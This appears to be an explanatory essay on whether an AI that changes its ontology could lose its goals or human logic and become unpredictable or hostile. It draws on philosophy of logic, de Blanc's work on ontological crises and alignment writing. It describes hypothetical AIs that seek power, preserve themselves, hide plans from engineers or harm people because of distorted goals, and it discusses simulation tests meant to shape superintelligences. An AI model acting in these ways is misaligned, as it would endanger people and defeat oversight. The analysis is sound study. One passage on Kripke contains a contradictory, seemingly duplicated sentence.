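# Would an AI that adopts a new ontology become unpredictable or hostile?

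## The worry, the reply and the terms they use

An artificial intelligence (AI) learns in training to describe the world with certain basic entities and laws, and it may later describe it with different ones. Some researchers fear that an AI that changed its worldview this deeply would lose the goals it learned in training, or stop reasoning in ways that people can follow, and so become unpredictable or hostile. Others reply that a capable reasoner changes its mind gradually and alters itself only when it decides to.

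In an invented case, engineers train an AI on ordinary physics and put it in charge of a city's electricity grid, with the goal of wasting as little energy as possible. Later they move it into a simulated world with different physical laws, where it keeps learning for a long time. In that world, energy can appear from nothing and machines run without fuel. The AI's old predictions fail every day, so it works out new laws that predict better. Then the engineers put it back in charge of the grid.

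How much anyone should fear the returning AI depends on what exactly changed in it, and saying that takes a few terms.

An AI's ontology is the set of basic entities, properties and laws it uses to model the world. Before the move, the grid AI's ontology includes energy as a quantity that nothing can create or destroy. Its world model is its whole set of beliefs about how the world works, expressed in that ontology, such as how long a gas turbine takes to start, when demand peaks and what a storm does to power lines. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the world model as the component of an agent that models the exterior world and lets the agent make better-informed decisions, but here the term means the beliefs themselves, wherever in the machine they sit. An agent can also have several ontologies at once. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago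 site about existential risk, makes this point about people. A physicist, for example, thinks in quantum fields at work and in tables and chairs at home.

The training frame is wider than either and includes the concepts, reasoning habits and goals that an AI acquires in training. Nobody is sure what this frame consists of in a language model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes one account, the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah. On this account, a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose beliefs and goals people can describe in roughly human psychological terms. On a rival hypothesis, the "Shoggoth view", the underlying network only plays the part of the Assistant and has goals of its own. If that were right, people would know less about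 the training frame even before any ontology changed.

Human logic means the rules of inference and consistency that people use in reasoning and mathematics, chiefly classical logic and probability. People follow these rules only loosely. *Aristotle's Original Idea* (2025) cites experiments in which human reasoning correlated only modestly with classical logic, and recounts how AI researchers gave up classical logic early on as a theory of everyday thought. They turned to non-monotonic logics, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then takes that back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Human logic is therefore best read as the standard by which people correct each other, and an AI that sometimes reasons badly or takes back a conclusion has not abandoned it.

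The last basic term is the utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. The grid AI's utility function gives lower numbers to states that waste more energy. Programmers don't write such a function into today's language models, so it is an idealisation, but it helps to state one difficulty exactly. The function can only score states that the AI's ontology describes. If the AI returns with an ontology in which nothing corresponds to "wasted energy", the function can't score the states that ontology describes. An agent whose goal refers to things that its new ontology no longer contains is in an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, an entry on a forum about rationality and AI, uses the phrase more loosely for what any agent goes through when its model of reality changes, and gives the example of a believer who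 loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences from scratch.

### Four kinds of novelty

An AI can learn something new without changing its ontology. If the grid AI learns that the neighbouring city has a power station it had never heard of, it adds that fact to its world model and keeps the same ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls this an ontic shift, and reserves "ontological shift" for coming to believe or disbelieve in a whole class of entities, or for fundamentally rethinking what those entities are. For example, an AI would undergo an ontological shift if it decided that there are no dogs because the category was an illusion, but only an ontic shift if it learned that Fido exists.

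The simulated world has new physics, with different laws and perhaps different basic entities. Human science has gone through a similar change, most famously in the move from classical to quantum physics. De Blanc (2011) applied that example to artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

Adopting new mathematical axioms is different, because it need not change any belief about the physical world. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point not on a given line runs parallel to that line. Replacing that axiom with one that allows many such parallels gives hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Mathematicians who make this change reason about different objects, but they prove theorems with the same rules of inference that Euclid's students used.

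A new logic changes the rules of inference themselves. Intuitionistic logic does without the classical law that every statement is either true or false. Paraconsistent logics block the classical step from a contradiction to any conclusion. Even so, a reasoner can explore a new logic without adopting it. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (Benzmüller, 2017) embeds many other logics, including non-classical ones, in classical higher-order logic, so that a statement in the embedded logic becomes a statement in the classical one. An AI that works this way can explore a very strange logic while still running on human logic. It gives up human logic only if it replaces the classical logic in which the others are embedded.

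People who talk about an AI living under "other laws" tend to confuse new physics with new logic. The grid AI's simulation has new physics, but nothing in the story so far gives it a new logic.

An ontology change also differs from unfamiliar input, which engineers call distribution shift. Suppose the grid AI trained on mild winters and now faces a record frost. Demand rises beyond anything in its training data and the AI may make serious mistakes, but it still represents the world in terms of turbines, cables and conserved energy. An AI's ontology can also change while its input stays the same. According to *ontology identification*, a LessWrong page on how to tie an AI's goal to the things in its world model, an AI would probably run into trouble long before it discovered any new physics, simply by finding a more efficient way to represent the thing its goal mentions. The two problems need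 different remedies. More data on cold winters would help with the frost, but no amount of it would settle what "waste" should mean to an AI that no longer believes in conserved energy.

### The worry in five premises

Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. The AI meets a new ontology, for instance in a simulated world with other laws.
2. It adopts that ontology as its own way of modelling the world.
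3. It then gives up human logic (the logic route), or it keeps its logic while its goal loses its meaning or comes out distorted (the goal route).
4. It still acts effectively.
5. Its acts harm people.

The argument needs all five, and the step from meeting an ontology to adopting it is easy to overlook. A person can play a video game for a thousand hours without coming to believe that gravity works the way it does in the game. An AI might likewise work out that its surroundings are a simulation. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some clues. Our universe contains vastly more computing resources than it takes to run an AI, while most games and simulated environments are much smaller than the AI inside them. Our laws of physics, and the primates that evolved under them, are also the kind of thing that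 could produce a real AI, unlike the laws of Minecraft. A grid AI that noticed this would leave the simulation with detailed knowledge of a place where fuel is unnecessary, but it would keep its old ontology.

If the AI does adopt the new ontology, the logic route goes roughly as follows. The AI picked up its habits of inference in training because they led to right answers. In the other world, habits that used to work keep failing. If the AI treats the rules of logic as habits too, open to revision on the same evidence as its beliefs about fuel, it may drop them along with the rest. People would then no longer be able to predict its behavior by asking what follows from its beliefs and goals, which is their main way of doing so.

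The goal route requires none of this. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by promoting compassion and church attendance. Once it has a complete scientific understanding of humans, it concludes that souls do not exist, which means its goal refers to nothing. Every inference may be sound, and the better the AI reasons, the sooner it reaches this conclusion.

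*Ontology identification* gives a less dramatic version, in which the AI's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they define diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, and they make the carbon atom a basic element of the AI's ontology. The AI then learns nuclear physics. The common-sense response would be to reinterpret "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons", but nothing in the AI's design tells it to do so. According to the page, nobody had even a candidate formula for that step. Again, the AI has made no logical mistake, so a proof that no mind could ever reject human logic would not rule out this kind of problem with its goal.

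The worry also requires that the AI still be able to act effectively. LessWrong lists an AI that loses all ability to comprehend the world as one possible outcome of an ontological crisis, but such an AI would threaten nobody. The dangerous AI is one that has a broken goal but is still competent. This fits the goal route better than the logic route, because making a plan requires inference.

### Unpredictable is one thing, hostile another

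People who voice the worry often say "unpredictable" and "hostile" together. An AI is unpredictable when people cannot forecast its actions well enough to rely on them. It is hostile when it acts against people's interests, whether from ill will or because its goals conflict with theirs. Tegmark argues that, of the goals we can now program, only purely physical ones, about energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent. He also argues that we have no reason to expect any of these goals to favour human survival. An AI with such a goal could achieve it better by getting rid of us, even if it felt no hatred.

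The grid AI could be unpredictable or hostile without being both. It might switch power stations on and off in an order its engineers can't understand while keeping the whole city's lights on. Or it might cut off the hospitals at six every evening to power its own computers, which would be hostile but easy to predict. Hostile systems may be fairly predictable in some other respects too. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, names resource acquisition, power-seeking and self-preservation as instrumental goals central to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Instrumental goals are ones that serve almost any final goal. You could therefore guess that an AI with a badly distorted goal would still seek electricity and computers, even if you didn't know what it would use them for.

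### The reply

Those who think the worry is overblown make two claims. The first is that a general reasoner revises its beliefs gradually. An AI that knows a great deal has many beliefs that a strange experience leaves unchanged, and it can test each revision against them. Physicists who adopted quantum mechanics kept their everyday beliefs about objects such as bridges. *Ontology identification* predicts something similar for any realistic AI. Such an AI would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, so a discovery about what atoms are made of need not change its beliefs about wings. The same page says that nobody had proposed a formal theory of reasoning with such layered maps. If the claim is right, the grid AI would revise its beliefs in many small steps, and at each step it or its engineers could notice its goal starting to change.

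The other claim is that self-modification happens only by choice. Self-modification is a change that an agent deliberately makes to its own code, weights, goals or rules of reasoning. An agent can judge such a change only by its present goals. The grid AI would keep its concern with waste, because giving it up would not reduce waste. Tegmark, drawing on Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, calls this incentive to keep one's present goals "goal retention". He asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones.

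He isn't convinced by it, though. People often change their goals dramatically as they grow wiser, and they use contraceptives even though, he says, evolution built them to reproduce. An AI that came to understand itself might likewise find its programmed goal banal.

The example of the souls shows one difficulty for the second claim. The AI learns something and its goal stops referring to anything, although neither the AI nor anyone else has edited it. This would happen even if an AI modified itself only by choice. When engineers go on training the AI inside the simulation, the training process rewrites its weights, and the AI doesn't choose that either.

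### Who has voiced the worry

Most of the early discussion took place on and around LessWrong. The forum carried a link to de Blanc's paper in May 2011, an informal typology of ontology crises by Stuart Armstrong that October, and a post by Wei Dai about ontological crises in humans in December 2012. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, brought the problem to his own field in 2014. These writers mostly have the goal route in mind. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* is closer to the logic route, because it considers whether an advanced AI might think in ways that people cannot match up with their own at all. Its main concern is interpretability, the effort to understand an AI by inspecting its internal workings. An AI that thought in alien concepts would be harder to read and could more easily hide its reasoning. The essay has one example of the goal route, in which engineers give an AI some safety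 property, such as a willingness to accept correction, and the AI then stops believing that human beings exist. It describes the result as potentially catastrophic but leaves open how much of a problem this will be in practice.

Talk of alien minds has since spread well beyond the forum. Pierucci and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls advanced AI an "alien mind", and note that he is referring to its origin and uneven abilities. Other writers use "alien" to describe goals, or scientific ideas that people would be unlikely to think of but could follow once they heard them. Pierucci and colleagues make the stronger proposal that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate such a distinction inside the model, switch it on and measure its effects on behaviour, but still be unable to say what it distinguishes. They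 write that whether trained models contain any such distinctions is an empirical question.

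## Whether a mind could reject human logic

On the logic route, the grid AI gives up human logic while in the simulation. Strange physics alone gives it no reason to do so, because physical laws can differ completely while the rules of inference stay the same.

### Other worlds that run on the same rules

The simulated world is a program on an ordinary computer. A programmer can make energy appear from nothing by writing a line of code that adds a little energy to a machine's total at every step. The processor runs that line with the same logic gates it would use to run payroll software. In the simulation, two joules and two joules still make four joules, and a turbine is still either running or not running.

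The AI also has to use its logic to notice that the physics is different. It might reason that if nothing could create energy, a machine without fuel would stop within the hour. The machine hasn't stopped, so something here can create energy. This inference is called modus tollens, which concludes "not P" from "if P, then Q" and "not Q". An AI without it could watch the machine run for a year and never have a reason to give up its old law.

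New mathematical axioms don't change logic either. In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami showed how to build hyperbolic geometry inside Euclid's. The hyperbolic plane becomes a disc without its edge, and a "line" becomes a straight chord across it. Through any point that isn't on a given chord, you can draw many chords that never meet the first one inside the disc, so the hyperbolic axiom about parallels is true there. Any contradiction in hyperbolic geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's.

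Set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics, has rival versions. The axiom of choice says that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, some set contains exactly one member of each. With this axiom, mathematicians can prove that a solid ball splits into finitely many pieces that reassemble into two balls of the original size. Some mathematicians prefer to work without the axiom. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the other standard axioms, if they are consistent, neither refute the axiom of choice nor imply it. Mathematicians who disagree about the axiom still accept these proofs because they share a logic.

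To reject human logic, then, the grid AI would have to blame its logic for its failed predictions. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that could ever be reasonable.

### The case that experience can change logic

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine thought a mind could reject human logic. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he pictures everything we believe as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When a prediction fails, something in the fabric has to change, but the failure doesn't determine what. You can keep any belief if you change enough of the others, even if you have to dismiss the contrary evidence as a hallucination. By the same reasoning, "no statement is immune to revision", including the laws of logic. Quine's example is the law of excluded middle, which says that "P or not P" is always true. Some had proposed dropping it to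 simplify quantum mechanics, and Quine saw no difference in principle between doing that and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

If Quine is right, an AI could one day have good reason to change its logic. But the same essay explains why that would usually be a last resort. People tend to disturb their beliefs as little as possible. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street gives up the belief that there are some, and keeps arithmetic. The grid AI can repair its predictions by giving up one law about energy. If it gave up modus tollens instead, it would have to reconsider everything it had concluded by that rule, and it still couldn't predict the machine.

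Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, went further in 1968 and proposed a specific change to logic. Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *Is logic empirical?*, divides Putnam's proposal into three claims. The first is that quantum mechanics gives us a reason to revise logic, much as general relativity gave us a reason to revise geometry. The second is that the revised logic is the true logic everywhere, not just in physics. The third is that once we accept it, the paradoxes of quantum mechanics disappear, including Schrödinger's cat, which the usual theory seems to leave neither alive nor dead.

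Putnam wanted to give up the distributive law, which seems too obvious to doubt. Under this law, "p and (q or r)" is equivalent to "(p and q) or (p and r)". For example, if it is Monday and either raining or snowing, then either it is Monday and raining, or it is Monday and snowing.

A physicist can measure an electron's spin along any direction and always gets one of two results, "up" or "down". Let p mean that the spin is up along the x direction, q that it is up along y, and r that it is down along y. Quantum mechanics represents each statement by a line through the centre of a space, which we can picture here as a flat sheet. The electron's state also has a direction on the sheet. A statement is true if the state lies on its line, because a measurement would then be certain to confirm it.

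Quantum logic gives "and" and "or" a meaning in this picture. "And" stands for the overlap of two regions. "Or" stands for the smallest region that contains both, where only the centre point, a line through it or the whole sheet can count as a region. The two sides of the distributive law then come out as follows:

1. The lines for q and r are different, so the smallest region containing both is the whole sheet. "q or r" is therefore true of every electron.
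2. The overlap of p's line with the whole sheet is p's line. "p and (q or r)" is therefore true whenever p is.
3. The lines for p and q cross only at the centre, which doesn't represent any state. "p and q" is therefore never true, and neither is "p and r".
4. Combining two statements that are never true gives another one that is never true. "(p and q) or (p and r)" is therefore never true.

So if the electron's spin is up along x, the left side of the law is true and the right side is false. Putnam gives a similar example in *How to Think Quantum-Logically*, with a particle he calls Oscar. Oscar has some position and some momentum, but no position and momentum exist such that Oscar has both.

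Putnam hoped that this would explain what happens when physicists fire electrons at a screen through two slits. If each electron goes through one slit or the other, classical reasoning suggests that the pattern should be the sum of the patterns produced with each slit open alone. Instead, bands appear, as if each electron were a wave passing through both. The classical reasoning uses the distributive law to go from "the electron hit this spot, and it went through slit 1 or slit 2" to "it hit this spot through slit 1, or it hit this spot through slit 2". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), success would have been a remarkable case of experience defeating our intuitions about logic.

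Few philosophers now think he succeeded. According to Bacciagaluppi, almost everyone in the debate, eventually including Putnam, came to agree that quantum logic would not solve the paradoxes. One can also accept everything in the spin example and keep classical logic, by treating the quantum "or" as a new word for a new way of combining statements about measurements. We still have the ordinary "or", which makes "q or r" true only when the state lies on one of the two lines and which obeys the distributive law. Bacciagaluppi grants that quantum logic suits statements about quantum measurements. To show that it should replace classical logic everywhere, Putnam needed a further argument, and experiments alone could not supply one. Whether there is such an argument may depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Bacciagaluppi finds that on two well-known interpretations, quantum logic can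 at most exist alongside classical logic. On the many-worlds interpretation, he thinks one can argue that the classical "and" and "or" emerge from the quantum ones.

*Quantum Logic and Meaning* asks why quantum logic, if it is the real logic, does not apply to sets and natural numbers. Cook argues in *Logic, counterexamples, and translation* that even a counterexample to the distributive law would not by itself support quantum logic, since the right way to translate an English sentence into symbols depends on which logic you already assume. The four steps above have a related weakness as an argument for giving up classical logic, because they use ordinary geometry and classical reasoning throughout.

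The debate bears on AI in one way. Bacciagaluppi observes that someone who thinks we know logic independently of experience is unlikely to revise it because of a discovery about particles. Such a revision is more attractive to someone who thinks logic is abstracted from the inferences that seem to work in everyday language. A language model learned its habits of inference from text, so Quine's picture may be roughly accurate about how it was made, whether or not it is accurate about people.

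### The case that no mind could reject all of it

In *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, imagined beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. He said their thinking would be a new kind of madness. Philosophers now call such beings logical aliens.

Philosophers disagree about what would be wrong with a being that rejected the laws of logic. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends the view that these laws hold independently of us, so beings whose thinking contradicted them would be making mistakes. On another view, following the laws is part of what thinking is, so a being that broke them all would not be thinking at all. *The Logical Alien*, a collection on the work of the philosopher James Conant, examines this second view, versions of which Conant has found in Frege, Wittgenstein and Putnam. Descartes held nearly the opposite view. According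 to Conant's summary in *Search for Logically Alien Thought*, Descartes took the laws of logic to be only contingently necessary, meaning that they bind us but could have been otherwise.

The worry about AI assumes that a logically alien AI would still act effectively, and both readings of Frege's beings count against this. If the beings are merely mistaken, such an AI is possible, but it will constantly get things wrong. If they aren't thinking at all, the AI has no plans, so it can't act effectively.

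Neither view explains what would happen if an AI tried to exchange its logic for another. For that, philosophers often turn to a story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Finn, in *The Adoption Problem and Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic*, retells it. A Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

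The Tortoise won't accept the conclusion, Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept another premise, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." He can keep adding premises like this forever. The Tortoise lacks the habit of moving from premises to a conclusion, and no additional premise can replace that habit.

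Saul Kripke turned this into an objection to Quine and Putnam. In Finn's retelling, Harry has never used universal instantiation, the rule that lets you go from "all ravens are black" to "this raven is black". He believes that all ravens are black, but when you tell him about a raven in a dark room, he doesn't conclude that it is black. You explain to him that every universal statement implies its instances, and he believes you. But that is itself a universal statement, so he would need the rule he lacks to apply it to the ravens.

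Romina Padró calls this the adoption problem. People can't adopt a basic rule of logic unless they already reason by it, in which case they don't need to. *Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) gives universal instantiation and modus ponens as the main examples. Modus ponens lets you infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". According to Finn, the problem arises because such rules govern their own use. Modus ponens tells you what to do with an "if" statement and is itself an "if" statement. Kripke concludes that logic can't be like geometry. You can adopt a new axiom about parallel lines and work out what follows, but you already need a logic to work out what follows from a new one.

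Suppose the grid AI blames its failures on its rules of inference. It might reason that if its rules keep failing, it should drop them, and that they do keep failing, so it should drop them. This argument uses modus ponens, one of the rules it would be dropping. The AI might stop using modus ponens anyway, but it would then have no way to work out what to do next.

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argues against the idea of a way of thinking that no one could translate into ours. To translate a speaker, you have to assume that most of what they believe is true and roughly consistent by your own standards. Otherwise you can't match their words to anything. If the grid AI reported that breaker 12 was open and not open, an engineer would first suspect that "open" meant two things, or that the report covered two different moments. If every sentence came out absurd,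 the engineer would sensibly conclude that the translation was wrong.

Davidson's argument makes a competent mind with wholly alien logic hard to conceive, but it doesn't guarantee that we could interpret every dangerous machine. It is more about when we could recognise thought than about what an AI might do. If engineers could make no sense of the internal states of an AI running a power station, Davidson might deny that it was thinking, but hospitals could still lose power.

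Quine later argued in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that someone who seems to deny a law of logic has only changed the subject. If a person accepts "P and not P", then by "not" they no longer mean what we mean by it. Wittgenstein had imagined people who could be interpreted in this way. They sell wood by the area of ground a pile covers and ignore its height. If you spread out a small pile, they say there is now more wood and charge more. They may be bad at measuring wood, or they may use "more wood" to mean a wider pile. If Quine is right about every case, nobody has ever rejected a law of logic, because every apparent rejection is a new use of words.

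### People who have changed their logic

Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, replies that people do change their logic. When he was a student at Oxford, some of his contemporaries adopted intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle. Williamson thinks they were wrong, but he has no doubt that they changed their logic.

He also explains how, using an imagined philosopher called Phil who decides that you can only verify "P or Q" by verifying P or verifying Q. For many statements we can verify neither the statement nor its negation, so Phil stops accepting excluded middle. He does this by training himself out of the old habit and imitating how intuitionists reason until it comes naturally, rather than by writing a new rule into his head. Some of his automatic thinking may never change, just as physicists keep some of their untrained intuitions about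 moving objects. On this account, accepting a logic means having certain habits, which people can pick up by imitation without deriving them from instructions.

Williamson also rejects the charge that such people are only changing the subject. Intuitionists accuse classical logicians of making mistakes, which would be absurd if the two groups were just using words differently. Intuitionists also speak ordinary English, in which "not" and "or" have meanings that don't depend on any one speaker's theory. The two meanings also can't always coexist. If you put a classical "not" and an intuitionistic "not" into one language, each with its usual rules and free to apply to any sentence, you can prove that they are equivalent, so the intuitionistic one obeys the classical rules too.

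Others accept part of Kripke's argument. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that the regress doesn't arise for every rule of inference, and doesn't affect the rules that matter in debates about revising logic. Harry wouldn't need excluded middle, for instance, to apply an instruction. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think the adoption problem depends on natural assumptions that one can resist, but conclude that Quine's view still fails in full generality, because revising a theory itself takes reasoning.

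Logical pluralists think that more than one logic can be correct. JC Beall and Greg Restall, who defended this view in a 2006 book, start from the usual idea that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true. They then point out that a "case" might be a complete possible world, in which every statement is true or false, or a partial situation that leaves some statements open. Each choice gives a different logic, and they consider each a legitimate way to make "valid" precise. An AI that moved between such logics would be doing something some human logicians recommend.

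I would not apply Kripke's argument to AI training without a qualification.

 

Kripke's argument offers less reassurance about AI training. Harry can't pick up a rule by being told it, but training doesn't work by telling a neural network rules. It adjusts the network's weights directly, so it could add or remove a habit of inference without the network ever accepting a statement about logic. The arguments from Carroll and Kripke therefore limit only what an AI could do to its own logic by reflection.

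### Dropping one law and carrying on

Paraconsistent logic shows how much reasoning can survive the loss of a classical law. In classical logic, a single contradiction implies everything. Suppose one sensor tells the grid AI that breaker 12 is open and another tells it that breaker 12 is not open, and the AI believes both. It can then reason like this:

1. Breaker 12 is open.
2. So breaker 12 is open or the hospital is on fire. (If a statement is true, so is any "or" statement that contains it.)
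3. Breaker 12 is not open.
4. So the hospital is on fire. (One of the two had to be true, and it wasn't the first.)

The same steps would prove any other claim, including that the hospital is not on fire or that the moon is made of coal. People don't reason this way when they find two conflicting entries in a database.

The philosopher Graham Priest's "logic of paradox" blocks the last step. It allows a statement to be true, false or both. Suppose "breaker 12 is open" is both and "the hospital is on fire" is only false. Then line 2 is at least true, because its first half is. Line 3 is also at least true, because the negation of a statement that is both true and false is also both. But line 4 is only false. The step from 3 to 4 can therefore lead from truth to falsehood, so it isn't valid.

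Losing that step matters because engineers use it all the time. If the fault is in line A or line B, and it isn't in line A, they send the crew to line B. A paraconsistent reasoner can still use the step as a rule of thumb where it has no reason to suspect a contradiction. The logic of paradox also loses modus ponens, for the same reason, when "if P, then Q" just means "not P or Q", so some paraconsistent logicians add a separate "if" that keeps it.

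An AI that switched to the logic of paradox would not start drawing conclusions that classical logic doesn't allow, because every inference valid in the logic of paradox is also valid in classical logic. The same is true of intuitionistic logic, and Bacciagaluppi notes that quantum logic is also strictly weaker than classical logic. Starting from the same beliefs, an AI using any of these three would draw fewer conclusions than a classical reasoner. It could still end up with different beliefs. An AI using the logic of paradox might accept some contradictions as true, and Williamson points out that intuitionistic mathematics contains theorems that classical mathematicians reject. But logicians have written down the rules for all three logics, so people could work out what such an AI would infer.

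### What incoherence costs

Human logic also includes probability, and the loss from breaking its rules can be calculated. Suppose the returning AI thinks there is a 70% chance of a power shortage tomorrow and a 50% chance that there won't be one. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%.

Suppose also that the AI will pay a contract's expected value, calculated from its own probabilities. A trader sells it two contracts. The first costs £700 and pays £1,000 if there is a shortage. The second costs £500 and pays £1,000 if there isn't.

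| | Shortage | No shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Price of both contracts | £1,200 | £1,200 |
| Payment from the first contract | £1,000 | £0 |
| Payment from the second contract | £0 | £1,000 |
| Result | −£200 | −£200 |

The AI loses £200 whatever happens. If it does this every day, it loses £73,000 a year, and the trader doesn't need to know anything about electricity. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If the AI's probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy the contracts from it instead. At 40% each, the AI would sell them for £800 in total and then have to pay out £1,000.

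Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. If an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees it a loss. If they obey the rules, no such set exists. An AI might never meet a trader who exploits its incoherence, but incoherence can also cost it money in other ways. Suppose backup power is worth buying whenever the chance of a shortage is above 60%. If the AI estimates the chance of a shortage directly, it gets 70% and buys. If it estimates the chance of having enough power, it gets 50%, infers that the chance of a shortage is also 50%, and sells the backup. It pays a fee on each purchase and sale.

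An agent can avoid a Dutch book and still hold false beliefs. An AI that wrongly believed machines run without fuel could be coherent, and so could a hostile one. The argument also makes the classical assumption that exactly one of the two contracts will pay. An intuitionist who thought that some contracts would never settle either way would need somewhat different rules. But an AI that followed no such rules would be easy to exploit, which makes it a poor candidate for the competent adversary that people worry about.

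### Simulations with altered mathematics

The simulated world described so far has strange physics but ordinary mathematics. A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, proposes simulating worlds where mathematics and logic also appear different.

The post's author accepts that no simulation can make 2 + 2 equal 5. Instead, the simulators would edit the simulated creatures' minds so that they never thought about certain parts of mathematics and believed in invented parts. The simulators would also edit what the creatures observed, so that predictions based on the fake mathematics always seemed to come true. In one example, a group of old women rule a world through magic, and whenever they reason about the universe from first principles, the simulators make them believe that mathematics proves magic should exist.

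The aim is to influence powerful AIs. The simulators would watch how creatures who believed they were all-powerful treated weaker ones, and reward those who were kind. A real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) could never be certain that it wasn't in such a test, even if mathematics seemed to rule that out. It might therefore spare a tiny part of the universe for humans, just in case.

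Making an AI reject human logic would take an enormous amount of editing. Suppose the simulators make the grid AI believe that 2 + 2 = 5 but leave the rest of its arithmetic alone. It still calculates that 2 + 2 = 4, so it can conclude that 4 = 5. Subtracting 4 from both sides gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals 0. The AI can now prove that the city has no turbines, and also that the city has a million more turbines than the AI thought. To keep it from noticing anything odd, the simulators have to block one of these steps in every calculation where the steps might come up. The author answers that whenever a creature discovers an inconsistency, the simulators can rewind its thinking and edit it so that the creature doesn't make the discovery.

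One commenter doubted that people would ever understand the inside of a superintelligence well enough to fool all of it. The author replied that the creatures in the tests needn't be superintelligent, and that a friendly superintelligence could do the editing in the far future. Another commenter objected that an AI that doubted logic would have no way to work out what its simulators wanted. They might want it to be kind to humans, octopuses or rocks. The author concedes that an AI can't imagine every false piece of mathematics, because the procedure it would use to imagine a world where 2 + 2 = 5 already calculates that 2 + 2 = 4.

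The proposal is speculative, and its purpose is to make AIs kinder. There is no world in which the creatures could observe false mathematics, so someone has to keep altering their minds to make them believe it. This matters for the logic route because anyone who could do that to the grid AI could also change its goals directly, without changing its arithmetic.

### What is left of the logic route

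An AI might still revise part of its logic. Williamson's account of how people do this seems right, and training could also change an AI's logic without the AI reflecting on it. Such an AI might reject the law of excluded middle or tolerate contradictions in its database. Engineers who assumed it used classical logic would sometimes mispredict its behaviour, so they would need to find out which rules it used. But the change in logic would not give the AI a new reason to harm anyone.

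An AI might instead lose its logic altogether. It would then be fully unpredictable, but it could not work out that cutting one power line overloads another, or that hiding a plan from its engineers requires keeping its reports consistent. It could still do a lot of damage in the minutes before someone disconnected it, as a failing control system can today, but it could not carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it.

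Partial failures of reasoning are harder to dismiss. People reason badly about some subjects and very well about others, and an AI could too. The grid AI might start to misjudge probabilities in one narrow area, such as rare storms, while still managing everyday demand better than any engineer. The arguments of Frege, Kripke and Davidson don't rule this out, because they concern minds that reject basic logic as a whole. The AI's mistakes about storms could leave a city without power, but they would be accidents and wouldn't make it better at pursuing a harmful goal.

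## What happens to a goal when the world model changes

An AI can reason well and still end up with a goal that no longer matches the world it believes in. De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its ontology, the movement of atoms determines temperature, so a programmer can write the goal as a rule about atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, and its new ontology may not include them. This is an ontological crisis. Until the goal is translated into the new ontology, the agent can't rank the outcomes it now predicts.

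Programmers could avoid this by never letting the agent change its ontology, but such an agent would not be very powerful. De Blanc instead looks for a mechanical way to translate the goal into the new ontology.

### Translating the goal

He considers only simple world models called finite state models. In such a model, the world is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world enters a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both the new state and the reading can also depend on chance.

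Two kinds of table describe the whole model. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A single table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U gives a number to every state of O₀, and the agent needs numbers for the states of O₁. The method has four steps:

1. Take a map φ from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, which means that it can translate a new state into a mixture, such as "half old state 2, half old state 3".
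2. Score each new state by translating it with φ and averaging the old utilities of the result. This gives a new utility function, written U∘φ.
3. To find a good φ, pair it with a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, and test how well each model predicts the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate that result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and states that correspond should produce the same sensor readings.
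4. Add up all the mismatches and search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

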